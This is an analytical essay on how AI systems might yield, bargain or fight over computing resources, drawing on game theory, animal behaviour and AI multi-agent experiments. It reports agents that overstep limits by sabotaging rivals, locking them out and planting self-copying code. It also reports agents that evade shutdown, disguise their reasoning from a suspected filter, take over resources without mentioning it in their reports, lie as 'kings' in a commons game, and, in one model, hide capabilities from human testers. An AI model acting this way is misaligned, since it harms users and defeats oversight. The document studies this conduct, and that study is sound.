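AI systems might solve commitment problems that states cannot. A government cannot prove what its successors will do, but an AI system's rival could inspect the code that will make its decisions. In the two-period example, B could run software that gives A 0.7 in the second period whatever happens, and A could read that software before agreeing. Dafoe and colleagues count credible commitment among the main abilities that cooperative AI would need, and give the example of a driver who will let another car into the lane only if that car commits to moving on. They suggest that cryptography and trusted hardware could help to make commitments credible.

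Inspection works best for short, simple programs. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, and a rival could read all of them without learning how the model will behave in a new situation. Goldstein makes this point about humans trying to understand AI. A more capable AI system might do better, but it would need to be confident about how its rival would act after becoming much stronger, and nobody has tested the rival in that situation.

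B could also show A one program and run another. A would need to know that the program it had read controlled all of B's machines, including any that B had not mentioned. Trusted hardware could confirm what is running on a particular chip, but not that B has no other chips. A fast-growing system will probably replace its own software, so the promise would also have to bind later versions of B, even though keeping it would leave them 0.7 worse off.

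Inspecting a rival's code may itself shift power. A leader that reads the code can look for flaws to attack and copy whatever works better than its own. The weaker system most needs to reassure the leader, but it also risks the most by revealing its code. The two could give their code to a neutral program that reported only whether each system would keep the agreement, but they would then have to trust that program and the machine it ran on.

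A penalty that someone else enforces is more practical. B could leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it by breaking the agreement. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth at least 0.7, which a system with few machines may not have. A cloud company could also limit both systems' computing power without understanding their code, since it controls the hardware and can measure what each system uses. Such a limit would meet the requirement of Chadefaux's model by preventing the shift in power instead of relying on B's restraint afterwards.

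This works only while the company controls the hardware both systems depend on. If B can get machines from other providers, or break into theirs, the company's limit does not bind it. Commitments between AI systems are therefore less credible once the systems have taken control of their own machines and people can no longer enforce the commitments.

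## Subordination without fighting

A weaker AI system does not need to trust its rival's promises if yielding is already its best choice. Two systems may therefore stay at peace even if they could never enforce an agreement. Whether this peace lasts depends on what the weaker system could gain by resisting, and on whether that changes.

### The game of Chicken

Game theorists study yielding with a game named after two drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves. In Chicken, each player chooses either hawk, which means pressing its claim, or dove, which means giving way. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

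| | Player 2 chooses dove | Player 2 chooses hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses dove | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| Player 1 chooses hawk | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

The game has two equilibria in which one player is the hawk and the other the dove. In a third, both choose at random. If the opponent chooses hawk with probability h, a player gets 5 − 15h on average from choosing hawk and −2h from choosing dove. These payoffs are equal when h is 5/13, or about 38 percent. Each player then gets about −0.77 on average, and both choose hawk about 15 percent of the time.

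Fixed roles avoid these clashes. The dominant player gets 5 and the subordinate gets −2, for a total of 3, compared with −1.54 when both randomise. The subordinate's own payoff falls from −0.77 to −2. Yielding is still its best choice if it thinks the chance of facing a hawk is above 38 percent, because two hawks get −10 each. Taking turns would give each player 1.5 on average, but a dominant player whose rival already yields has no reason to agree.

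### Pecking orders among learning agents

Rachum and colleagues found that learning agents can settle into fixed roles on their own, though this is an early result from small systems that could only play Chicken. They trained 300 populations of six equally strong agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour through trial and error to raise its score. They paired the agents at random for each round, and the only information each agent received was its opponent's identity.

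The agents formed stable pecking orders. The researchers counted one agent as dominant over another if, when the two met, it played hawk over 55 percentage points more often than the other did. The populations arrived at 248 different hierarchies, so which agent came out on top was largely arbitrary. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a coin toss had decided which agent dominated in each pair, about 98 percent would have contained one.

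In a six-agent hierarchy without cycles, an agent's average payoff per round depends on how many others it dominates:

| Agents it dominates | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2 |

Only the lowest agent does worse than the −0.77 it would get if everyone randomised. In a larger group, most members therefore gain from the hierarchy, including some that usually yield. But with only two systems, the subordinate is always the lowest.

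The hierarchies depended on agents recognizing each other. In further tests, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced an opponent's identity with a random number. The more often they did this, the weaker the dominance relationships became. An agent that cannot tell its opponents apart cannot choose to yield to one while challenging another. AI systems might have the same difficulty if many copies of a model looked identical, or if one system acted through many accounts.

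Hierarchies could also outlast most of their members. The researchers placed two trained agents in a new population with four untrained ones. In the median case, 80 percent of the relationships among the newcomers matched those in the original population, compared with about 50 percent by chance. The trained agents kept playing hawk against the agents they had learned to dominate, which punished any newcomer that resisted. But in early tests with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another. Rapidly changing AI systems might have similarly unstable ranks.

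Current language models seem more cautious. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. On the four games about risk, including two versions of Chicken, 20 of the models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. Two models that both play dove get 0 each and need no hierarchy, but this peace is fragile because a model that switched to hawk would get 5 every time.

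Language models respond to rank. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, asked pairs of models to rate how positive film reviews were, then let each revise its rating after seeing its partner's. When both were copies of the small model GPT-4.1 nano, the copy titled junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59 percent of trials, compared with 24 percent for the copy titled senior expert.

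Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with an older, weaker model. When the weaker model had the junior title, it deferred in 78 percent of trials and the stronger model deferred in 37 percent. When the titles were swapped, both deferred about 75 percent of the time, so the titles produced no hierarchy. The models had nothing to lose by deferring, so this is weak evidence about whether they would give up computers. But it suggests that an assigned rank may not be enough to subordinate a more capable model to a less capable one.

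### Contests between unequal animals

Differences in strength can settle a dispute before it becomes a fight. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and only then lock antlers. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, explain that the early stages of such contests involve little effort or risk but reveal less about who would win. The rivals that go on to the later stages are mostly well matched. *Zebrafish aggression on the sub-second time scale* reports that the larger fish became dominant in 20 of 25 fights with a clear winner. Fights tended to be shorter when the size difference was greater, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation in duration.

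An AI system's strength is harder to see than a stag's, so two very unequal systems could fight as if they were well matched.

A weaker contestant also has more reason to yield if it keeps something by doing so. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because only one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge in each fig. Leimar and McNamara conclude that dangerous fighting evolves when a contestant has little to look forward to after losing. An AI system that expected its rival to delete it would likewise have little reason to yield, but it would have more reason if it could keep its ten computers.

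*Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* (Cant and Young, 2013) describes a model in which a large enough difference in strength makes the weaker animal stop fighting. Two animals compete for a prize, and their fighting reduces its value. If success depends on the ratio of their efforts, peace is impossible, because any effort would win the whole prize against an opponent that made none. If success depends on the difference between their efforts, an animal that makes no effort still gets a share.

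Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort destroys one unit of it. Success follows the formula Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest for differences in computing power. In that formula, k sets how much an advantage matters, and here it equals 4. The table compares equal rivals with a pair in which the weaker side's effort counts 40 percent as much as the stronger side's.

| | Equal strength | Unequal strength |
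|---|---|---|
| Effort of the stronger side | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Effort of the weaker side | 0.25 | 0 |
| Payoff of the stronger side | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Payoff of the weaker side | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Cant and Young call the unequal outcome one-sided peace. Here the stronger side benefits and the weaker side loses nothing, unlike with the fixed roles in Chicken. The stronger side must still spend a fifth of the prize on keeping the weaker side subordinate. If k is below 2, neither side makes an effort, because they would gain too little from fighting to justify the damage.

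Very large inequalities in wealth may instead lead to fighting. Raihani and Bshary (2020), in *Punishment*, describe a model by Hare, Reeve and Blossey in which individuals respect each other's possessions because owners retaliate against raiders. Once the gap between those who hold resources and those who seek them passes a critical level, raiding becomes the norm until the gap shrinks. The model concerns unequal possessions rather than unequal strength, and Powell found that a mismatch between the two makes war likely. An AI system with ten computers might raid one with a thousand if it was good at breaking in and had little to lose from retaliation.

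### What a peaceful bargain guarantees the weaker side

A peaceful settlement can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, makes this argument about humans and AI. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal, and the stronger side can lower the weaker side's by threatening to take what it has. Suppose system B has ten computers before it meets system A, which could seize eight of them. B is then better off accepting any deal that leaves it more than two. If they agree that B keeps four, they avoid a fight and waste nothing, but B has lost six computers.

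In Mohseni's model, a stronger party that does not care about the weaker one leaves it as well off as before only if the weaker party has enough leverage. Leverage has two sources:

- **Dependence** is the fraction of its output that the stronger party would lose without the weaker one's help.
- **Imposable cost** is the damage that the weaker party could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most the stronger party could produce.

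A deal that protects the weaker party, B, is possible only if the stronger party, A, would lose enough without it. A's loss from going without B's help, plus the damage B could do, must exceed the share of resources B needs to be as well off as before. Suppose B needs 10 percent of all the computers, and A would lose 5 percent of its output without B's help. If B could destroy another 3 percent, A will not leave B that much. If B could destroy another 7 percent, the deal becomes possible but not certain. If A had nearly all the bargaining power, B would get little more than what it would have without a deal (its disagreement point) or the minimum it needs to keep helping, whichever is higher.

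Both sources of leverage can shrink as A grows. A may learn to do B's work itself, and the same amount of damage from B becomes a smaller fraction of A's output. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

B's help must also be hard to replace. If several identical suppliers compete to offer a service, each ends up with only its disagreement payoff, however much A depends on the service. A hundred small systems that all clean data for A would have little leverage unless they bargained as a group, but one small system that controlled the password server would have a lot.

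If A does not need B and B cannot harm A, B has to rely on A caring about B's interests. Suppose A loses nine times as much output by leaving B enough computers as B gains from having them, with both payoffs measured on the same scale. A would then leave them only if it gave B's payoff at least 90 percent of the weight in its decisions. The required weight approaches 100 percent if A's goals are insatiable and it keeps finding more productive uses for the computers. Mohseni accepts that a strong party may leave a weak one alone if the strong party can get what it wants without taking anything.

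Competition among strong systems can weaken this restraint. Systems that leave the weak a share have fewer resources to copy themselves than systems that take everything. In Mohseni's model, the takers spread unless their expected penalty at least equals the share the others give up. If restrained systems leave the weak 10 percent and monitors catch half the takers, each one caught must lose at least 20 percent of its resources.

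If the monitors come from the same population, the outcome also depends on the initial share of takers, because takers do not police each other. With a 40 percent penalty in the same example, takers die out if they start below half of the population and spread if they start above half.

The results on dependence, damage and replaceability apply equally well to a pair of AI systems in which one is weak and the other strong. They require only that the two have different goals, can affect each other, and divide resources according to what each could get without a deal. The result on sanctions also applies if systems with more resources make more copies of themselves.

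Other parts of the model apply less well to relations between AI systems. Mohseni compares humans' position with the world before AI, but two AI systems that have always shared a data centre have no earlier period to compare with. The model also lets humans halt AI development if they expect to lose by its next stage, whereas a system with ten computers can rarely stop a larger one from growing. Developers try to make AI care about people, but they have less reason to make a strong system care about a weak one.

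### When the subordinate grows, hides its strength or finds allies

Some subordinate animals avoid conflict by limiting their own growth. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) describes coral-dwelling gobies that live in groups ranked by size, where only the largest fish breed. In laboratory tests, a dominant fish tolerated a much smaller one but drove out one close to its own size. It had good reason to, because dominant fish often lost their own place when paired with the largest subordinates. In intact groups, subordinates stopped feeding as they approached the size that would provoke eviction. The gobies avoid something like a preventive war by limiting their future strength, much as the rising side does in Chadefaux's model.

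Cant argues that such threats work if the punishment is severe, reaches the right target, and has a trigger that both sides know. Eviction in banded mongooses does not reliably meet the first two conditions. Dominant females evict subordinates that breed but often let them return, and they sometimes evict females that have not bred. So subordinates do not hold back from breeding to avoid eviction, and evictions are common.

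A leading AI system might have trouble meeting these conditions. It could not punish the right system if it did not know which one had taken a machine, and a subordinate might not know how much growth the leader would tolerate. A goby also has to be careful about growing because it cannot easily shrink again, but an AI system could test the leader's limits by renting a few more computers and giving them up if the leader objected.

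A subordinate that can hide its growth has less reason to limit it. Mohseni models a similar problem, in which humans would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it as one. Suppose such systems are rare enough that humans do not halt every AI as a precaution. A capable AI then gains by hiding its abilities if the loss from hiding is less than the value of continuing to operate, multiplied by the chance that tests fail to expose it. If continuing is worth 10 and tests expose 30 percent of AIs that hide, an AI gains by hiding whenever the loss is less than 7.

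In the model, friendly and hostile systems both hide for this reason, so concealment is not evidence of hostility. A leading AI system would have the same difficulty telling harmless subordinates from hostile ones. It might attack a harmless subordinate that had hidden its growth out of fear, or tolerate a hostile one until that subordinate was strong enough to fight.

Subordinates could change the balance of power by forming alliances, even if none of them became stronger individually. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, simulate groups whose members become more willing to help each other after they win a fight together. In the simulation, a coalition's strength is its members' average strength multiplied by the square of their number. If strength were proportional to computers, ten allied systems with ten computers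 each would have an even chance against a single system with a thousand. If strengths simply added up, an even chance would require a hundred such allies. The square rule comes from models of battles between armies, and it may overstate the benefit of numbers in attacks on computer networks.

Alliances in the simulations often appeared suddenly. A small increase in group size, or in how often members noticed each other's conflicts, could turn a group without alliances into one with a very strong alliance, so a leader might get little warning. Members of the same alliance did about equally well whatever their own strength, but some alliances could do much better than others, so inequality in the whole group did not necessarily fall.

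The strong can also form alliances. Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, lists 19 sets of observations of male primates. The most common type of coalition was higher-ranking males against a lower-ranking one in 11 sets, and lower-ranking males against a higher-ranking one in only 5. *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates* likewise found that most coalitions among wild crested macaques targeted a male ranked below all of the allies. Coalitions were rare but changed the males' ranks.

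In Ihara's models, the choice of ally depends on how the winners divide the prize. With three rivals and a fixed prize, the two weaker ones never unite against the strongest if allies share equally, because each is more likely to win with the strongest as its ally. They may unite if allies divide the prize according to strength, since the strongest would then take most of it. A leading AI system could therefore make a revolt less likely by sharing its gains equally with the next strongest system.

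## AI agents competing for one server

The agents that formed pecking orders could choose only between hawk and dove. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, equally strong agents competed for a server and could use any method they thought of.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The researchers ran three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth virtual machine held a program written in Python. One copy had instructions to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. All three had administrator rights on the fourth machine, so any of them could stop the others' programs or close their accounts. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic carried out 120 runs per model.

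Compromise was hard because the agents could not convert one program entirely into three different languages. They could fight over which language to use, let one agent choose, or stop and ask a person what to do.

In every model tested, agents that found their work undone soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although the others were only following their own instructions. The agents then protected their own versions and sabotaged the others'. They closed each other's accounts and wrote programs that kept searching for rival programs and shutting them down. Some planted harmful code that appeared to come from another agent, and some of the code could copy itself. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its version as a rival's so that the rival's guard program would leave it alone.

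The set-up gave each agent a strong reason to strike first. Suppose control of the server is worth 1 to each agent, each loses 0.1 in a fight, and all three are equally likely to win one. If the other two hold back, an agent gets 1 by locking them out and an average of 0.33 by agreeing to draw lots. If the other two attack, it gets an average of 0.23 by joining in and nothing by holding back. An agent whose only goal is to carry out its own instructions therefore does best by attacking in either case, even though all three would do better by drawing lots than by fighting. This is close to Powell's explanation of surprise attacks.

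Some agents also saw a lockout as a way to end the fighting. A Mythos Preview agent considered removing the other two agents' administrator rights. It called this very aggressive and possibly harmful to real colleagues, but weighed it against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable.

### How the runs ended

A run was settled if one agent locked the others out (force), all but one refused to carry on (passivity), or all three agreed on a way to end the dispute (truce). If none of these happened within four hours, Anthropic counted the run as not settled.

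Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, or about 118 out of 120. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or remained unsettled, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours, as Mythos 5 did.

The agents that made peace had usually realized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they left written apologies alongside the code, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly".

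Better information clearly helped the agents make peace, as Fearon's account of private information would suggest. But it cannot fully explain the peace, because the three instructions were still incompatible after the agents understood them. At least two agents also had to be willing to leave their own task unfinished.

Anthropic suspects that the main difference between the models was whether an agent considered how the others would see its actions and react to them. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating. Their unsettled runs came closest to a lasting conflict in the experiment, and the agents in them were equally strong.

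### Winners that gave control back

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out but later undid the lockout, and all three agreed to a truce. Anthropic recorded these runs as truces, so the 98 percent figure for Mythos 5 includes runs in which an agent first won by force.

These reversals count against the idea that an AI system with exclusive control will keep it. The owners removed OpenAI's agents from the machines the agents had seized in July, whereas the winners in these runs gave up control themselves. The agents that had lost access were still in a weak position, because they got it back only when the winner chose to return it. A winner with a stronger reason to keep the server might not have returned it.

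More skilled models used force more quickly. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before resolving the dispute peacefully, and Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating. But greater skill did not make peace less likely in every model, since Mythos 5 was among the most capable models in the test and almost always ended with a truce. The comparison also doesn't show that skill leads to peace, because the newer models were trained differently too.

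Training can change how aggressive a model is. Anderson cites Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

Anderson thinks the agents in the server experiment pursued their goals too eagerly, and expects more intensive training to make small mistakes in people's instructions more likely to cause conflict. The agents on the server held too firmly to their own plans, but taking up a group's plan too readily is also dangerous, as it was when agents attacked Hugging Face. Training that corrects one fault could make the other worse.

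### Tournaments and the users who lost

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They tested how well the program performed in each language and agreed that the winner would take over the code. In the example Anthropic describes, Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded.

As with Powell's suggestion of drawing lots, the losers of a tournament could attack anyway. On the server, the losers accepted the result even though nobody enforced it. This suggests that Mythos 5 agents can sometimes keep an agreement that leaves them worse off without an outside guarantee, at least when no more is at stake than the language a program is written in.

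The tournament was less fair than a lottery because the Rust agent expected to win a test of performance. It described its own proposal as self-serving but principled, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measures that favored it. An agent that is better at designing such tests could repeatedly get its way without force, and its rivals might never see the result as a defeat.

A truce among agents can also fail the people they work for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, an independent reply to the experiment, points out that two of the three users in a tournament lost what they had asked for under an agreement they had no part in. For those two users, the result was much the same as if the Rust agent had locked the other agents out.

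At most one user could have had the whole program in their preferred language, so some disappointment was unavoidable. The fault was that agents who held a tournament chose the language themselves, whereas those who stopped and asked for a person left the choice to the users. The essay therefore recommends rules that agents cannot rewrite on who may change a goal, who can halt the work and who decides whether it is finished. A coordinator with real authority could have prevented the dispute by choosing one language before the work began.

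In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security firm BreachLock, called conflict a foreseeable result of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act on them. In the same article, Kevin Surace, head of the identity firm Token, said he wants to prevent agents from disabling each other's accounts or expanding their own permissions. These limits would have made lockouts on the server much harder, but the agents' instructions would still have been incompatible. Both firms sell security products, so they have an interest in describing the danger as serious.

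Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs compared the agents with human developers, who would message a colleague and take days to sort the matter out. Agents have no such cooling-off period. That is dangerous if they can do lasting damage within minutes, but speed also helped end the disputes, since most runs with the newer models settled within two hours. Krell also said that the agents did not report their sabotage to the people in charge. That cannot be true of all the runs, because many truces included a written account of the conflict and a request for human help.

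### Whether such clashes happen outside the experiment

The researchers created the conflict deliberately by giving the agents incompatible instructions and the power to shut each other out. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so the 98 percent figure cannot predict how often real disputes would end peacefully. The experiment can show how a dispute develops, but not how often disputes begin. Anthropic published the experiment as a blog post without the code, which makes it hard for others to repeat.

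The set-up is partly realistic. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes a common situation in large software projects, where several programmers each give a task to their own agent and the agents may not know about each other. The tasks are usually different but compatible, so all the programmers can get what they want if the agents avoid overwriting each other's work.

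Agents can fight even when their instructions are compatible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes an accidental clash inside the company between agents solving mathematics problems. A fault in the software that launched them put some of them in the same working folder, where they shared files and a request limit. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They disguised their programs, launched decoys and wrote programs to remove duplicates.

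Some agents also wrongly believed that a safety filter was searching their reasoning for forbidden words and stopping them, so they began to reason in disguised terms. This was the only such case the company's monitoring had found, but it involved the same model that almost always reached a truce on the server. Shared files and a limit on requests were enough for fighting to break out.

### Different models and unequal power

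All three agents in a run were copies of one model, which probably affected the results. In another of Anthropic's tests, identical agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others. They settled on the same strategy and all began betraying each other at the same moment. Identical agents may also make peace more easily, since they tend to reach the same conclusion together. A truce requires all three to agree. If three unrelated agents each had an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, they would reach a truce only 73 percent of the time. One agent as persistent as Sonnet 4.6 might prevent a truce altogether.

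Models from other companies also take resources that are already in use. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from six families on 268 cases. In each case, the agent needed something that an existing task was using, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. The agent was technically able to disrupt that task but had no clear permission to do so. In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent completed its own task and caused the existing one to fail. GPT-5.5, for example, shut down a running service to free a processor, started its own job there and reported only that the job was running.

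In 31.9 percent of successful takeovers, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Instructing agents to leave existing tasks alone made takeovers less common but did not eliminate them.

ClashBench comes closer to testing the effect of unequal power than the server experiment, where the agents started as equals. In ClashBench, the agent could stop the existing task, an ordinary program or booking that could not retaliate. Agents often did so, which ended the dispute. The results support the prediction that a stronger system will seize what it needs from a weaker one, but not the prediction that the two will keep fighting. That might have been different if the weaker side could respond.

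### Longer contests and unequal budgets

Four hours is too short to show whether a winner would keep control of the server, and the winner had little to gain from keeping it. Controlling the server did not help an agent acquire more machines, so an early lead could not grow. No agent had to fear a rival growing stronger, which removes the usual motive for preventive war.

In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) studied competition over a longer series of tasks. Each agent had to reconstruct programs under its own deadline, and all needed time on one shared machine. Before each round, they bid with credits, exchanged private messages and voted on the order in which they would use the machine. The researchers examined more than 1,500 records of this work from eight models.

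The agents developed lasting rules that nobody had given them. They returned favours, tracked reputations and sometimes gave up an advantage to honour an earlier deal. One reasoned that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." These arrangements appeared mainly in recent, advanced models, and only when agents could remember earlier tasks. The agents on Anthropic's server had no shared past, so they may have fought more than agents that expected to meet again.

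Cooperation between some agents could harm others. Kumar and colleagues found coalitions whose members gave each other time on the server even when an outsider had an equally good claim. In rare cases, an agent tried to divide its rivals.

The researchers also gave some agents a larger starting budget than others, which tests whether an early advantage lasts. The richer agents did better at first, but not later. However, they could not use their credits to take control of the server. A scheduler decided which agent could use it, and a limit on turn length kept any agent from taking it over.

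## Groups of AI agents with one powerful member

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what happens when one agent can seize a shared resource, which no agent could do with the shared server in SCARCE. Four copies of one model shared a pool of money, and in some versions of the experiment one copy could take everything the others had left.

### A shared pool and a ruler

The pool starts at $120, and a game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round an agent takes between $0 and $30, in steps of $3. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. Otherwise, the remainder doubles, up to a maximum of $120. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remains.

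There were four versions of the game:

- Four citizens with equal rights choose at the same time.
- Three workers choose first. A boss sees what they took and then takes up to $30.
- Three peasants choose first. A king sees what they took and can then take all the rest.
- The king also tells the peasants beforehand how much the pool holds, and may lie. The peasants know that the figure may be false.

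The pool recovers fully if at least $60 remains. If four citizens take $15 each, they leave exactly $60, and each earns $5 from what it took and $15 from what remains. If three peasants take $15 each and the king takes $60 of the $75 they leave, the king earns $23.75 and each peasant $8.75, but the remaining $15 grows to only $30. Copies of Llama 3.3 playing the king and peasants made exactly these choices in the first round. In the second round, the peasants took $9 each, which left $3, and the pool collapsed.

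That king earned $3.75 more in the first round than it would have by taking $15, but gave up about $20 in each later round. It could have had a larger share than the peasants for the whole game. For example, if the king takes $30 and three peasants take $9 each, $63 remains and the pool recovers. The king then earns $25.75 a round and each peasant earns $18.75, for a total of $82, slightly more than the $80 they would earn together if each took $15.

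Copies of GPT-5 played almost exactly this way when one of them was the boss. The boss took about $30 in every round, the workers took about $9 each for most of the game, and the pool lasted. This is subordination, since the workers made room for the boss's larger share. A worker in one of the o3 runs explained the same choice. It expected the boss to take $30, so it took only $9 to keep the pool full.

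### How often the pool survived

The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds for the six models that Borah studied most closely.

| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average fall from the equal version | | 53% | 77% | 87% |

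Five more models did better with a boss, and 22 of their 25 pools survived. With a king, the pool survived in every run with Gemini 3.1 Flash, in three of five with DeepSeek V3.2, and in none with the other three models.

A boss can take at most $30, while a king has no limit; the roles are otherwise the same. The limit mattered a lot for GPT-5. As boss, it took the maximum and did no lasting damage, but when it was king, the pool lasted only 3.8 rounds on average. GPT-4o held back as king, taking about $20 a round until the last round, when it took about $75. It reasoned that in the final month there was "no need to consider sustainability", which suggests it held back only while it could still gain from the pool later.

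Across all eleven models, the pool collapsed earlier when the leader took a larger share of what remained (a correlation of −0.86). Part of this correlation comes from how the share is measured. It is averaged over the rounds played, so a king that empties the pool at once scores close to 100 percent and survives for one round. The comparison between bosses and kings is better evidence because only the limit differs between them.

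Payoffs also became less equal. Borah's scale for four agents runs from 1, when all earn the same, down to 0.25, when one earns everything. Compared with the equal version, the score fell by 4 percent with a boss, 15 percent with a king and 29 percent with a king who could lie. Grok 4.1's games reached 0.25 when the king could lie.

In the six main models, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The figure was usually too low, which encouraged the peasants to take less. One GPT-4o king announced $100 when the pool held $120, then took $60 of the $93 that the peasants left. Lying did not make the pool collapse detectably sooner, but it moved money from the peasants to the king.

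A model might also take too much because its training data includes many stories about greedy kings. To check this, Borah reran the king version with two models, calling the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A". GPT-4o still preserved the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o mini still destroyed it in about one round. The names therefore don't explain the behaviour of these two models, though the other nine might respond differently.

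### Whether a ruined pool is a conflict

The collapses left everyone poorer, as a conflict would. But the peasants had no means to fight, because they could not punish the king, form an alliance against it or leave. The kings mostly overused a shared resource, and nobody could stop them.

Some of it was also short-sightedness. A GPT-4o mini king compared its possible payoffs for a single round and took $72 of the $78 available, which ended the game. The same model chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, so it could do the arithmetic. Borah's instructions gave the agents a formula for the current month's payoff and did not tell them to maximise their total over 12 months. A king that considered only the current month was arguably following the formula. Citizens had the same formula, but no citizen could take more than $30.

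The peasants' one way to respond was to take the money before the king could, and peasants in the o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 games often did. One o3 peasant reasoned that the king would take whatever was left, so its own best choice was to take the full $30. If all three peasants do the same, only $30 remains, and the pool cannot grow back beyond $60 even if the king takes nothing.

This resembles Fearon's commitment problem, because the king could not commit to holding back. The resulting rush for the money was the closest thing to conflict in the experiment, and it usually ended within a few rounds because no money was left.

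A king could sometimes prevent the rush by its actions. In one game, GPT-4o's king took nothing in the first round to show the peasants that it would hold back. The peasants took a moderate $12 each, and the pool survived.

### What five runs per version can establish

Five runs are enough to show a large difference. If the leader's role made no difference to GPT-5, the chance that all five pools would survive under one kind of leader and none under the other would be less than 1 percent. But five runs are too few to measure how reliable a model is. Even if GPT-4o's king kept the pool alive only 55 percent of the time, all five pools would survive about 5 percent of the time. For three of the six main models, including GPT-4o, Borah found no statistically significant difference in survival time between any two versions.

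The runs may also be less independent than they appear. Borah used a setting that makes each model choose its most likely next word, and all five of Gemini 3.1 Flash's runs with a king produced the same payoffs. When Borah allowed more randomness, the GPT-4o king lost the pool in one run out of five.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, so neither is close to the best models of late 2026. In Anthropic's server experiment, newer models made peace far more often than older ones. Borah's results show no such trend, since GPT-4o was a more restrained king than the later models GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini. Current models could therefore be better or worse rulers than these.

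### Bosses and kings among people

Borah adapted the game from an experiment with people. *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) put 280 students into 70 anonymous groups of four. The pool, the limits and the payoff formula were the same as in Borah's game, but each group played only once and the pool did not regrow. A group could earn $120 in total if nobody took anything, and $40 if its members took everything.

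Groups with a king earned significantly less than equal groups. Peasants left an average of $13.41 of the $30 that each could have taken, significantly less than people in equal groups left. The kings then took about $48 of the roughly $70 that remained. At these averages, a group would earn about $55. Cox and colleagues found no significant link between how much peasants left and what the king did next, so leaving more did not appear to protect them.

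Human groups with a boss earned about as much as equal groups when they shared a common pool. AI bosses did much more harm in Borah's six main models, perhaps partly because the pool in the AI game regrows between rounds. In the human game, a group that takes $66 from the pool instead of $60 loses only $4 in that round. In the AI game, a group that tries to take $66 every round shrinks the pool from $120 to $108, then $84, then $36, and empties it in the fourth round.

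The human experiment also had versions in which each person started with $10 and could contribute to a shared fund, which tripled the money. The possible payoffs were the same as with the common pool. Bosses added an average of $10.62 to this fund, out of a possible $30. Kings took $0.63 from it, far less than they took from a common pool. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity, because contributing one's own money looks generous, while leaving some of a common pool untouched does not. If AI agents have learned this tendency from human writing, they might seize idle computers that nobody clearly owns more readily than computers a rival has lent them.

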